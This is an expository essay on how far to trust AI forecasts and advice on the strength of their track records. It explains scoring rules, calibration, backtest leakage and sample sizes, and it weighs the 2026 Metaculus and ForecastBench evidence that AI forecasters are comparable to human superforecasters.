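# How far to trust AI predictions and advice on the strength of their track records

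## What is a track record, and when does trust match it?

A track record is the set of an adviser's past predictions or recommendations that someone has checked against what happened. People use track records to choose doctors, fund managers and weather services, and now also to decide how far to trust artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which forecast elections, prices and rainfall and recommend how to respond. Much of the vocabulary for discussing track records comes from meteorology, where forecasters put numbers on their uncertainty and found out the next day how they had done.

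Six weeks before an election, a tile importer is deciding whether to bring next year's order forward, which would cost £8,000 in storage and interest. One candidate, Smith, has promised a tariff on the importer's goods. If she waits and Smith wins, the tariff will cost her £100,000. She breaks even when Smith's chance of winning is 8%, which is the £8,000 cost divided by the £100,000 loss. An AI forecasting system gives Smith an 11% chance, so waiting carries an expected loss of £11,000 and she should order early. But if the events to which this system gives 11% happen only 5% of the time, waiting carries an expected loss of £5,000, and ordering early wastes £3,000 on average.

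She can't learn from the election which case she was in, since an 11% forecast is compatible with Smith winning and with Smith losing. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the 11% figure as an example and predicts that people who dismiss it as falsely precise from a human pundit will accept it from a machine. Even if they do, that gives her no reason to think the figure is right. It would help her to know how often things happen when this system puts them near 11%, on questions like hers.

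"Smith has an 11% chance of winning" is a prediction. It gives an event a probability, and anyone can score it after election day. "Order early" is advice. It depends on the importer's costs and on a claim about how each choice would turn out, and she will see the result of only one choice. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) draws a related distinction between a forecast's quality, which is how well it matches what was observed, and its value, which is how much it benefits people who use it to make decisions. If a system moves from 11% to a better-founded 20%, its forecast has improved in quality but is no more valuable to the importer, who orders early either way. The University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change* describes AI forecasts of the start of the monsoon that reached 38 million farmers up to four weeks before the rain.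 A rain gauge can be used to check the forecast date, but not whether a farmer who changed the planting to suit the forecast ended up better off.

### Trust and reliance

The standard account of what it means to trust a machine the right amount comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which predates modern AI and reviews research on autopilots, process controllers and similar equipment. It treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the person's resulting behaviour. An operator can trust an automatic controller but lack the time to switch it on. The importer may believe the 11% and still not order early because her warehouse is full. A survey of how much people say they trust an adviser therefore measures something different from a count of how often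 they follow it.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's ability. Lee and See's examples include the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in after the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Undertrust, which they call distrust, is trust that falls short of the system's ability. They cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

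A single overall level of trust is too coarse for most purposes, and Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is the extent to which large differences in capability produce correspondingly large differences in trust. Specificity is the extent to which someone trusts a particular function at a particular time, rather than the system as a whole. Someone who trusts a system's predictions about next month's election and the climate in 2080 equally, because its average score is good, has trust of low specificity.

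They also list three kinds of information that trust can rest on: performance (what the system has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A track record is evidence about performance. According to research they cite on personal relationships, trust based on understanding someone's motives is less fragile than trust based on reliable performance alone. If the same holds for machines, an importer who knows only her forecasting system's score should expect her trust in it to be fragile.

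"Calibration" also has an older meaning that applies to forecasts. Forecasts are calibrated when events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A system can be well calibrated in this sense while its users trust it too much or too little.

### Scoring a prediction

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give weather forecasters no reason to announce anything other than what they believed. For a yes-or-no question the Brier score is $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability of "yes" and $y$ is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it does not. Forecasters average it over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly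 double the modern figure.)

The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero for a certain and correct forecast and negative otherwise, so closer to zero is better. Here are both scores for a short record of four forecasts, using natural logarithms:

| Forecast of "yes" | Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | yes | 0.01 | −0.11 |
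| 80% | yes | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| 30% | no | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| 10% | yes | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| Average | | 0.2375 | −0.75 |
| Always 50% | | 0.25 | −0.69 |

Three of the four forecasts leaned the right way, yet the Brier score is barely better than that of someone who always says 50%, because the one confident miss contributes 0.81 of the total of 0.95. On the log score, this forecaster does worse than someone who always says 50%. The more confident the miss, the more the two scores differ. Had the last forecast been 1% instead of 10%, its Brier score would have risen only to 0.98, while its log score would have doubled to −4.6. A forecast of 0% for something that happens gets a Brier score of 1 and a log score of minus infinity, and the total log score then stays at minus infinity however many later forecasts succeed.

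Both scores are proper, which means a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the probability she believes. Under the Brier score, if she believes the chance is $q$ and announces $p$, her expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. The slope in $p$ is $2(p-q)$, so the expected score is lowest at $p=q$. Plain accuracy, the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%, lacks this property. It scores forecasts of 2% and 49% the same, although the importer should wait at 2% and order early at 49%.

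### What goes into a Brier score

Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who separated quality from value, also showed in 1973 that an average Brier score breaks into parts. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, write it as uncertainty plus miscalibration minus discrimination. To compute it, put all forecasts with the same stated probability $f_k$ into one bin. Let $w_k$ be that bin's share of all forecasts, $o_k$ the frequency of "yes" within it, and $o$ the frequency of "yes" overall. Then

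$$\text{Brier} = o(1-o) + \sum_k w_k (f_k - o_k)^2 - \sum_k w_k (o_k - o)^2 .$$

The first term, uncertainty, depends only on the questions, so no forecaster can change it. It is largest, at 0.25, when half the answers are yes. Miscalibration is the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Discrimination, which is subtracted from the score, measures how far the forecaster has sorted the questions into groups with different rates of yes answers.

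*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) uses a simple case to show why the parts matter. It rains on every odd-numbered day and on no others. The table gives four forecasters' results over a long run; the last row extends the paper's example.

| Forecast on odd / even days | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
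| 75% / 25% | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0% / 100% | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

The forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on half of those days, but the forecasts are useless to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The forecaster who says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one is miscalibrated but far more helpful, because a listener who has noticed the pattern can read 75% as 100%. Even the forecaster who is wrong every day separates wet days from dry ones perfectly, but with the labels reversed. Zhu and Ebert write in teaching material on forecast verification that statistical correction can always repair calibration but cannot supply discrimination that the forecasts lack. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone, especially since a forecaster can guarantee calibration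 without knowing anything about the weather.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a case in which calibration favours the less informative forecaster. One of a hundred cardinals will be elected pope, and a forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster clearly knew more but is less well calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly ranks the second forecaster ahead, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099, though the margin looks tiny.

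Calibration still matters a great deal for the importer, because she intends to take the 11% at face value. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that when a score is built from the decision-maker's own gains and losses, the miscalibration part of that score equals her regret, which is what she loses on average by acting on the stated probabilities instead of the actual frequencies. Miscalibration costs her money only when the stated probability and the actual frequency fall on opposite sides of her 8% break-even point. If the system's 11% events happen 5% of the time, her regret is the £3,000 from before. If they happen 9% of the time, the system is miscalibrated but her regret is zero, because she would also order early at 9%.

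Murphy's split suits a long series of forecasts of the same event, such as rain tomorrow, but most records of AI systems aren't like that. Merkle and Hartman point out that in a tournament mixing elections, epidemics and share prices, the overall frequency of "yes" means little because it depends on how the organisers worded the questions. Rewording some of them from "Will Smith win?" to "Will Smith lose?" can change the calibration and discrimination figures without changing the Brier score.

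### Compared with whom?

A forecaster with little skill could earn a Brier score of 0.10 if the events are easy to predict. Someone who knows only that a type of event happens with frequency $b$, and always forecasts $b$, can expect to score $b(1-b)$. That is 0.25 for coin flips and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance, so someone who knows only that great earthquakes are rare will get a better (lower) score than a gifted analyst of close elections. Percentages of correct answers have the same defect. As Astral Codex Ten observes, a perfect record of predicting whether the sun will rise is unimpressive.

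A score is hard to interpret without another score on the same questions to compare it with. Brier gave an example of ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. The comparison shows that the forecaster had some ability to tell wet periods from dry ones, which the 0.19 alone does not show. Forecasts can also be compared with those of a crowd average, a human expert or another AI system, and how much a better score shows depends on which comparison is used.

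Even when forecasters answer the same questions, the mix of questions affects their ranking. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events and no skill on the coin-flips has an average Brier score of 0.125, where lower is better. A second forecaster who knows only the base rate of the rare events, but improves on the coin-flips from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.10 and ranks higher. Anyone who mainly needs warning of rare disasters would still want the first forecaster.

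*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is a public test of AI forecasting in which every system must answer the same set of questions. If a system skips a question, the organisers fill in a neutral forecast, using the crowd's forecast for questions from prediction markets and 50% for questions generated from datasets. Without such a rule, a system could improve its average by skipping the questions it found hard.

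### Recorded before or after the outcome

ForecastBench also accepts only questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are made. Such forecasts form a prospective record, which is the most trustworthy kind and the slowest to build, since some questions run for ten years. While a market question is open, the organisers score forecasts by their distance from the crowd's current estimate, which is a useful stopgap but not yet a track record.

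A quicker alternative is a backtest, in which researchers ask the system about past events as though they hadn't happened yet and score the answers immediately. Backtests are vulnerable to leakage, which occurs when information about the outcome reaches the system that is supposed to predict it. A language model's training data may include reports of the event, and a web search restricted to earlier dates may return a page that was later updated. The question itself can also reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?", asked in 2021 and used in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a system can infer that the answer is no from the fact that the question was already settled in 2025.

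Even a faint leak is enough to distort the result. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as a shift from the forecast without leakage towards the true outcome. Suppose the forecast without leakage was 40% and the event happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. A half-strength leak raises the forecast to 70%, halfway to certainty, and lowers the score to 0.09. This is three quarters of the improvement that full knowledge of the outcome would give.

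An auditor also cannot detect leakage by checking whether scores worsen after the model's training data ends. Training data legitimately gives a model more information about the period just before that date, so a model without leakage can show the same decline. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on questions that all resolved after the models' training data ended, and four still showed the pattern that auditors read as leakage. They prove that backtest scores alone cannot separate skill from leakage, and that measuring leakage requires outside information, such as a comparable model known to be free of it. For the importer, a hundred forecasts dated before the events are better evidence than an excellent backtest that may be affected by leakage.

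### Choosing an adviser and convincing others

So far the importer has used the record for herself, to choose whom to listen to. For that she only needs to know how the system compares with her other sources, not how good it is in absolute terms. If it has beaten the polls, the pundits and her own guesses on questions like this one, she has reason to prefer it. She already accepts scored forecasts as the right sort of evidence.

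Her business partner may not be persuaded by the score. He may suspect that the company selling the system picked the questions, or believe that no one can assign a probability to an election result. To be persuaded, he has to accept that the questions are a fair sample, the scoring is sensible, and the past elections are relevant to this one. Astral Codex Ten describes the same difficulty with superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. A client who has paid for their answer must still persuade colleagues that it is meaningful.

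The essay's author asked two AI forecasting systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. The author's own movement was spending heavily on this cause. The systems gave chances of 1% and 2.2%. The author thinks it foolish to doubt such forecasters on ordinary elections and wars, but decided that this question lay outside what they are good at, and admitted that this was "a bad look." The excuse may be correct, but the systems' scores on elections and wars can't show that it is.

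## How good is the record of AI forecasters in late 2026?

On the usual kinds of forecasting-tournament question, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people. The newest evidence comes from Metaculus, a website where people and programs assign probabilities to public questions and are scored once the answers are known. Wilson (2026) reported on 1 December, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that ten professional forecasters had beaten a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a margin too small to distinguish from luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

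AI forecasters did roughly as well on two other scoreboards. In September, bots came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to anyone. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published its main finding under the title *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, thinks the institute overstated its case. The disagreement is over which humans the AI forecasters were compared with, and on which questions. Leakage isn't the issue, because all three records are prospective.

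### Bots against professionals

Metaculus compares the bots with the professionals on each question by the difference in their log scores. It divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, takes the natural logarithm and multiplies by 100. If the bots said 60%, the professionals said 66% and the event happened, the bots score −9.5. A score of zero means the two teams were equally accurate. The last column of the table converts each average score back into probabilities.

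| Season | Bots' average score | Clear win for professionals? | Bots' typical probability for the actual outcome, relative to professionals' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | −17.7 | yes | 16% lower |
| Mid-2025 | −20.0 | yes | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no | 0.3% lower |

The professionals also led in both of the 2024 contests, clearly in one of them.

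Metaculus's spring contest had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, which ranged from Tesla's quarterly deliveries to whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing. The ten professionals answered 99 of the questions, drawn at random. They had three days for each one, and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus chose the ten bots for the team by their results on the other 198 questions, so no bot could get onto the team through good luck on the questions that counted. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

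The professionals did better on 64% of the shared questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so the averages were close. The 95% confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Metaculus warns against calling this a tie, since a modest lead for either side would fit the data. But the interval rules out anything like the previous year's 20-point gap.

Summer's gap was smaller but less precisely measured. Wilson gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which means that if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 93.5% of the time. That implies a margin of error of about six points either way. A six-point deficit is equivalent to giving the actual outcome a 47% chance instead of 50%. So either the professionals or the bots could have a real but small lead. Chance could also easily explain the change from spring to summer.

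These results are for a hand-picked group of bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals. In the spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, and nine of the ten professionals individually outranked every bot, compared with only four in the summer. A buyer who picks a forecasting bot at random should expect considerably worse forecasts than the headline result suggests.

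Ordinary chatbots also do worse than the leading bots. Metaculus runs well-known models with one standard prompt and a news search, and in the spring the best of these came 18th of the 173. When Metaculus (2026) launched its current set of AI tests in February, it projected that models would pass the professionals by mid-2027. That projection was based on models run with a standard prompt, whereas most of the leading bots add their own research steps and combine several forecasts.

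### The Metaculus Cup

Hundreds of people and bots entered the summer Cup. They forecast, for example, the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would reach at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship. Entrants earn more points the closer their forecasts are to the truth and the longer they stay close. Bots may enter, but Metaculus gives them no prizes. The Hindustan Times reported that the season ended on 5 September with the first win by an AI. Its developer, Jeffrey Liang, said it took under 150 hours of work and a couple of thousand dollars. The bot beat entries from four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

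This is weaker evidence than the contest with the professionals, even though the bots' result looks better. The human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world, and they don't forecast as a team. The scoring also depends on how long a forecast stays close, which favours programs that can revisit every question daily over people, who have less time. And when many bots enter, the one that finishes first has probably had some luck, though Liang's bot was also leading a separate contest among AI systems at the time, so luck is less likely to explain all of its success. The newsletter Telling the Future, whose writer works with the forecasting startup Preseen, describes results like these as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. Its writer had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and now thinks they are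 close.

The next Cup won't add to the evidence for a few weeks, since Metaculus has it running until 1 January 2027.

### How ForecastBench compares forecasters who answered different questions

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software writes from templates and regularly updated data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half are market questions, which the organisers take from Metaculus, Polymarket and similar platforms. The two halves count equally towards the overall score. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because they often call for judgement about one-off events. Doing well on dataset questions depends on looking up many numbers and working out base rates, which suits machines.

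A new system appears on the main leaderboard only after 50 days, so that enough of its questions have resolved. A preliminary board shows results on dataset questions after about ten days, but these early rankings can change. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models stood above the superforecasters on the preliminary board in March 2026, but three of the four had dropped below them by mid-April as more questions resolved.

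The human forecasts in the comparison are much older than the AI ones. In *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis of the benchmark's data and code, Dominus (2026) found that they come from 39 superforecasters who forecast once, on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved. As Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds point out in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the latest AI systems answered none of those questions. Comparing raw Brier scores would therefore favor whichever group had the easier questions.

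The institute's solution is to adjust for difficulty. It measures a market question's difficulty by the squared error of the market's price on the day forecasts were due, and subtracts that from the forecaster's squared error. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. On the superforecasters' 57 questions, their average Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, giving them an adjusted score of −0.0173. The best AI system, from the startup Cassi AI, has an adjusted score of −0.0220 on a different, later set of questions.

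The leaderboard shows these figures on a scale where higher is better:

$$\text{Index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{A + C}\right)$$

Here $A$ is the adjusted score and $C$ is the average difficulty of all the market questions so far, which was 0.0769 in August. The formula gives the superforecasters 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. Someone who answered 50% to every question would get 50 if the questions were of average difficulty.

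Because $C$ changes as questions resolve, index values from different dates aren't comparable. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed. Comparing their April figure with Cassi's August figure would wrongly suggest that the humans were well ahead.

The adjustment also assumes that beating the market by a given amount is equally hard on both sets of questions. Forecasters in general do better relative to the market when its price is near 50%, so a set with many uncertain questions could inflate the score of whoever answered it. Dominus checked for this and found a tiny effect on the superforecasters' score, about 0.0006. A harder problem is that the markets themselves may have changed since 2024. Cassi's edge is more impressive than the superforecasters' was if prices have become more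 accurate, perhaps because traders now use AI, and less impressive if prices have become less accurate.

### What "likely parity" means

At the start of 2026, superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points. Bastani and colleagues projected that the gap would close in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute found several systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The systems had caught up on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system had just become the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. It breaks each question into sub-questions, searches for recent information on them and combines forecasts from several models.

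The institute tested the hypothesis that each system is exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four are above the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the institute could not reject equal accuracy for any of these systems.

That doesn't show that they are equal. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the tested direction 41% of the time. It isn't the probability that they are equal. A record as short as 57 market questions also tends to give a high p-value even when one side really is better. Dominus puts the 95% interval for the superforecasters' adjusted market score at −0.0354 to −0.0016, and Cassi's at −0.0403 to −0.0055. Those ranges are consistent with either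 side being substantially better. To demonstrate parity, the institute would have to say in advance what size of gap it would ignore, and then show that the real gap is smaller.

ForecastBench had tested 527 entries by August, and the best of that many will look better than it is, partly through luck. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one forecaster remarks that with enough evaluations, some system will beat the human score by chance.

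"Likely parity" is therefore a judgement about what the evidence suggests. It is reasonable for Cassi, whose estimated score is close to the superforecasters', but shakier for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries, whose lower p-values are more consistent with a human lead. The institute cautions that the results fit parity better than AI superiority, that they may shift as more questions resolve, and that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

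### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment replied within days. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections are specific enough to check. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* first objects that AI systems have improved continuously since July 2024, while the human forecasts they are compared with have stayed the same. The institute concedes the point. Human forecasters may well have improved too, since many now use AI for their research.

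The second objection is that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although research from the original superforecasting project found that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment says the benchmark averaged about eight forecasters a question. Even a basic client order gets at least 16, along with colleagues assigned to challenge the reasoning and a chance to revise. A reader of an earlier Forecasting Research Institute announcement complained that the benchmark is instead biased against AI, because it compares a single AI system with the median of a group of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one member. Both complaints can be right, because the human baseline is stronger than a typical superforecaster and weaker than a well-run team. The reader's complaint applies less to Cassi, which combines several models.

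The Metaculus contests help here because their professionals forecast in the same season as the bots and could talk to one another. Good Judgment praises the contests for keeping the human benchmark fresh, and cites them as showing professionals ahead "by a large margin." That was true in 2025, but in 2026 the margins were 1.25 points and then 0.26, so old forecasts and a lack of teamwork can't be the whole reason that AI forecasters look level with people on ForecastBench. The contests don't fully settle Good Judgment's objections, because the professionals had three days rather than months of updating, and the questions all resolved within a season.

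Good Judgment's third objection is about the questions. Good Judgment takes its own topics from people with decisions to make, and it doubts that ForecastBench's market questions require the judgement the institute says they do. Two of the institute's examples were whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports databases and climate records provide much of the information needed to answer both. ForecastBench also uses only yes-or-no questions, while most of Good Judgment's clients want probabilities spread over several outcomes or a range of numbers. Metaculus includes such questions. In the spring, its bots beat the professionals on numeric questions and lost on multiple-choice ones, but there were only 27 numeric questions and nine multiple-choice ones.

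This objection is the hardest to answer with existing data. A finance ministry could not use a better score on football and temperature questions to decide whose forecast of a coup to believe. But Good Judgment offers little evidence that its superforecasters keep a lead on its clients' questions. It says that it hasn't found AI systems to match them in client work, but that the sample is small.

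Good Judgment's main outside evidence is a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, market prices and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. By Good Judgment's account, the AI did no better than the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. The superforecasters beat the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, at which the Fed cut rates, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was for a time below 90%.

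The AI was tested on past Fed decisions, with controls against leakage of later information. Any leakage would have helped the AI, so its failure to beat the market is, if anything, stronger evidence against it. But the Fed holds only eight scheduled meetings a year, so the comparison covers little more than a dozen decisions. The September example is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one success at 100% could reflect either excellent judgement or overconfidence. When the event happens, a forecast of 100% beats one of 92% by only 0.0064 on the Brier score. If the Fed had left rates alone, the superforecasters' log score would have been minus infinity.

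### Same scores, different comparisons

Both sides accept scoring forecasts and agree on most of the numbers, but they ask different questions. The institute asks whether AI systems have reached a fixed human standard under the benchmark's conditions, and the evidence that they have is fairly good. There is much less evidence that they can replace a team of superforecasters working for a client, which is what Good Judgment wants to know. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* goes a little further than the institute, saying that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions. The contests with the professionals support "equal", but the evidence for "beat" so far comes mainly from the Cup.

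The institute has planned a new round of superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026, which would provide a more recent baseline. Good Judgment has said that if the round repeats the 2024 design, the new baseline will become dated too. It would prefer a continuing public contest in which forecasters update their answers and decision-makers choose the topics.

Whether AI systems or human superforecasters are more accurate matters little to the tile importer. The Hindustan Times reports that a superforecaster team's answer costs upwards of $10,000 and takes a week, while one of the AI services can answer in ten minutes for a few dollars. The team's forecast would cost her about as much as ordering early, so she has no reason to buy it. Her realistic alternatives to the AI are the polls, the pundits and her own guess, and a system that comes close to the professionals on questions like hers is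 probably better than that guess.

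## How much weight should a record of a given length earn?

An adviser who has been right 9 times out of 10 has the same success rate as one who has been right 450 times out of 500, but the longer record deserves more weight. How long a record needs to be depends on what we want to learn from it. Ten cases can be enough to tell a good adviser from a coin toss. Telling two good forecasters apart usually takes hundreds of questions, and showing that an adviser almost never makes a mistake can take tens of thousands of cases.

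### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose the tile importer also has an AI system that examines photographs of each pallet of tiles and recommends accepting or rejecting it. She unpacks the first 50 pallets to check, and finds that the system was right about 45 of them. What she wants to know is its reliability $r$, the share of pallets it would get right in the long run. Before looking at the record, she treats every value of $r$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After $s$ right answers out of $n$, Bayes' rule makes the probability of each value proportional to how well that value predicts the record:

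$$p(r) \propto r^{s}(1-r)^{n-s}, \qquad \text{with mean } \frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

This curve is a Beta distribution, and the method is the Beta-binomial rule. For 45 right answers out of 50, the mean is 46/52, or 88%. This is a little below the raw 90% because the uniform prior acts like one extra right answer and one extra wrong one. The table compares records of different lengths.

| Record | Importer's estimate of reliability | 95% range | Sceptical partner's estimate |
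|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 83% | 59% to 98% | 63% |
| 45 of 50 | 88% | 79% to 96% | 79% |
| 450 of 500 | 90% | 87% to 92% | 88% |

Her partner starts out as though he had already seen the system get ten pallets right and ten wrong. Their estimates differ by 20 percentage points after ten pallets, but by just over one point after 500.

A more familiar method takes the observed 90% and adds a margin of error based on the bell curve, which gives 82% to 98% for the 50 pallets. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the bell curve for large samples, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on it for short records. In the paper's simulations, which used as few as three cases, bell-curve intervals contained the true value less often than they should, while Bayesian intervals contained it as often as intended. The bell-curve method also fails for a perfect record, because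 it gives a margin of error of zero.

### Records without errors

Suppose the system gets 300 pallets right in a row. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a run would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, so an error rate much above 1% would rarely produce one. More generally, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about $3/n$ after $n$ cases without an error. At that error rate, the chance of getting all $n$ cases right is about $e^{-3}$, or 5%.

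That limit is pessimistic. Under the uniform prior, the importer's best estimate of the chance that the system gets the next pallet wrong is 1 in 302. But where a mistake would be disastrous, the limit is the figure that matters. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases without an error. A single mistake among the original 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

### Telling two forecasters apart

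We compare probability forecasts by their scores because they aren't simply right or wrong, and luck has a large effect on scores. Suppose an event has a true chance of 60%. The AI says 60% and the importer says 50%. If the event happens, the AI's Brier score is 0.16 and hers is 0.25, so the AI does better by 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the AI scores 0.36 and does worse by 0.11. On average the AI does better by 0.01 a question, but the difference on any one question is about ten times as large.

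*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) calculates that in conditions like these, a forecaster who is always ten percentage points off has a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay, a mathematician, concludes that he probably got lucky when he won his department's forecasting tournament for the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup, where he finished 0.002 Brier points ahead of a colleague who was copying the bookmakers' odds.

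To find out how many questions are enough, take the difference between the two forecasters' Brier scores on each question. Let $g$ be the long-run average of that difference, and $s$ its standard deviation, or how widely it varies from question to question. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number of questions that provides an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a conventional 5% significance test:

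$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{g}\right)^2$$

The 2.8 is the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors plus 0.84 to allow for bad luck. Without the extra 0.84, a true gap of two standard errors would go undetected about half the time.

The superforecasters' lead of 0.017 Brier points, which Bastani and colleagues reported at the start of 2026, is bigger than it looks. In the breakdown Aldous uses, a forecaster's expected squared error is the sum of an unavoidable part, which is the same for everyone, and the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability. A forecaster who was off by 13 percentage points on every question would therefore score only 0.017 worse than a perfect forecaster.

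We can get a realistic value of $s$ from *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), which compared AI models in pairs on between 1,152 and 1,502 Polymarket questions. Its published margins of error imply values of $s$ from 0.13 to 0.21, with a middle value of about 0.16. At 0.16, a gap of 0.017 reaches two standard errors after about 350 questions, and an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 700.

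| True gap in Brier score | Questions needed if $s$ = 0.065 | if $s$ = 0.16 | if $s$ = 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 37 | 220 | 380 |
| 0.017 | 115 | 700 | 1,200 |
| 0.01 | 330 | 2,000 | 3,500 |
| 0.005 | 1,300 | 8,000 | 13,800 |

Halving the gap between AI systems and the best humans quadruples the number of questions needed to show who is ahead, so the comparison takes longer as AI systems get closer.

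The 0.065 column reflects ForecastBench's comparison between superforecasters and market prices, using the margin of error that Dominus calculated. The value is low because the superforecasters could see a recent market price and often stayed near it. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) shows that if two forecasts are $a$ and $b$ and the true chance is $q$, luck gives the difference in their Brier scores a standard deviation of $2|a-b|\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is never more than the distance between the forecasts. Luck therefore has little effect on the comparison when forecasters nearly agree, which is why 57 questions were enough, though barely, to show that the superforecasters had beaten the market.

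This works only if both forecasters answer the same questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives the example of a forecaster who is always 1% closer to the truth than a rival. A question-by-question comparison would reveal the advantage, whereas separate margins of error for the two averages could easily hide it. ForecastBench can't compare its superforecasters with the latest AI systems this way, because the two groups answered different questions. The two margins of error that Dominus gives combine to an uncertainty of about 0.024 either way in the difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters on market questions. That is more than the superforecasters' overall lead in January.

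The Metaculus contests use shared questions, but not many. About 35 questions would have been enough to detect the 2025 gap of 20 points. If the true gap in spring 2026 was the 1.25 points that Metaculus measured, detecting it reliably would take about 1,650 shared questions, and the contest had 99.

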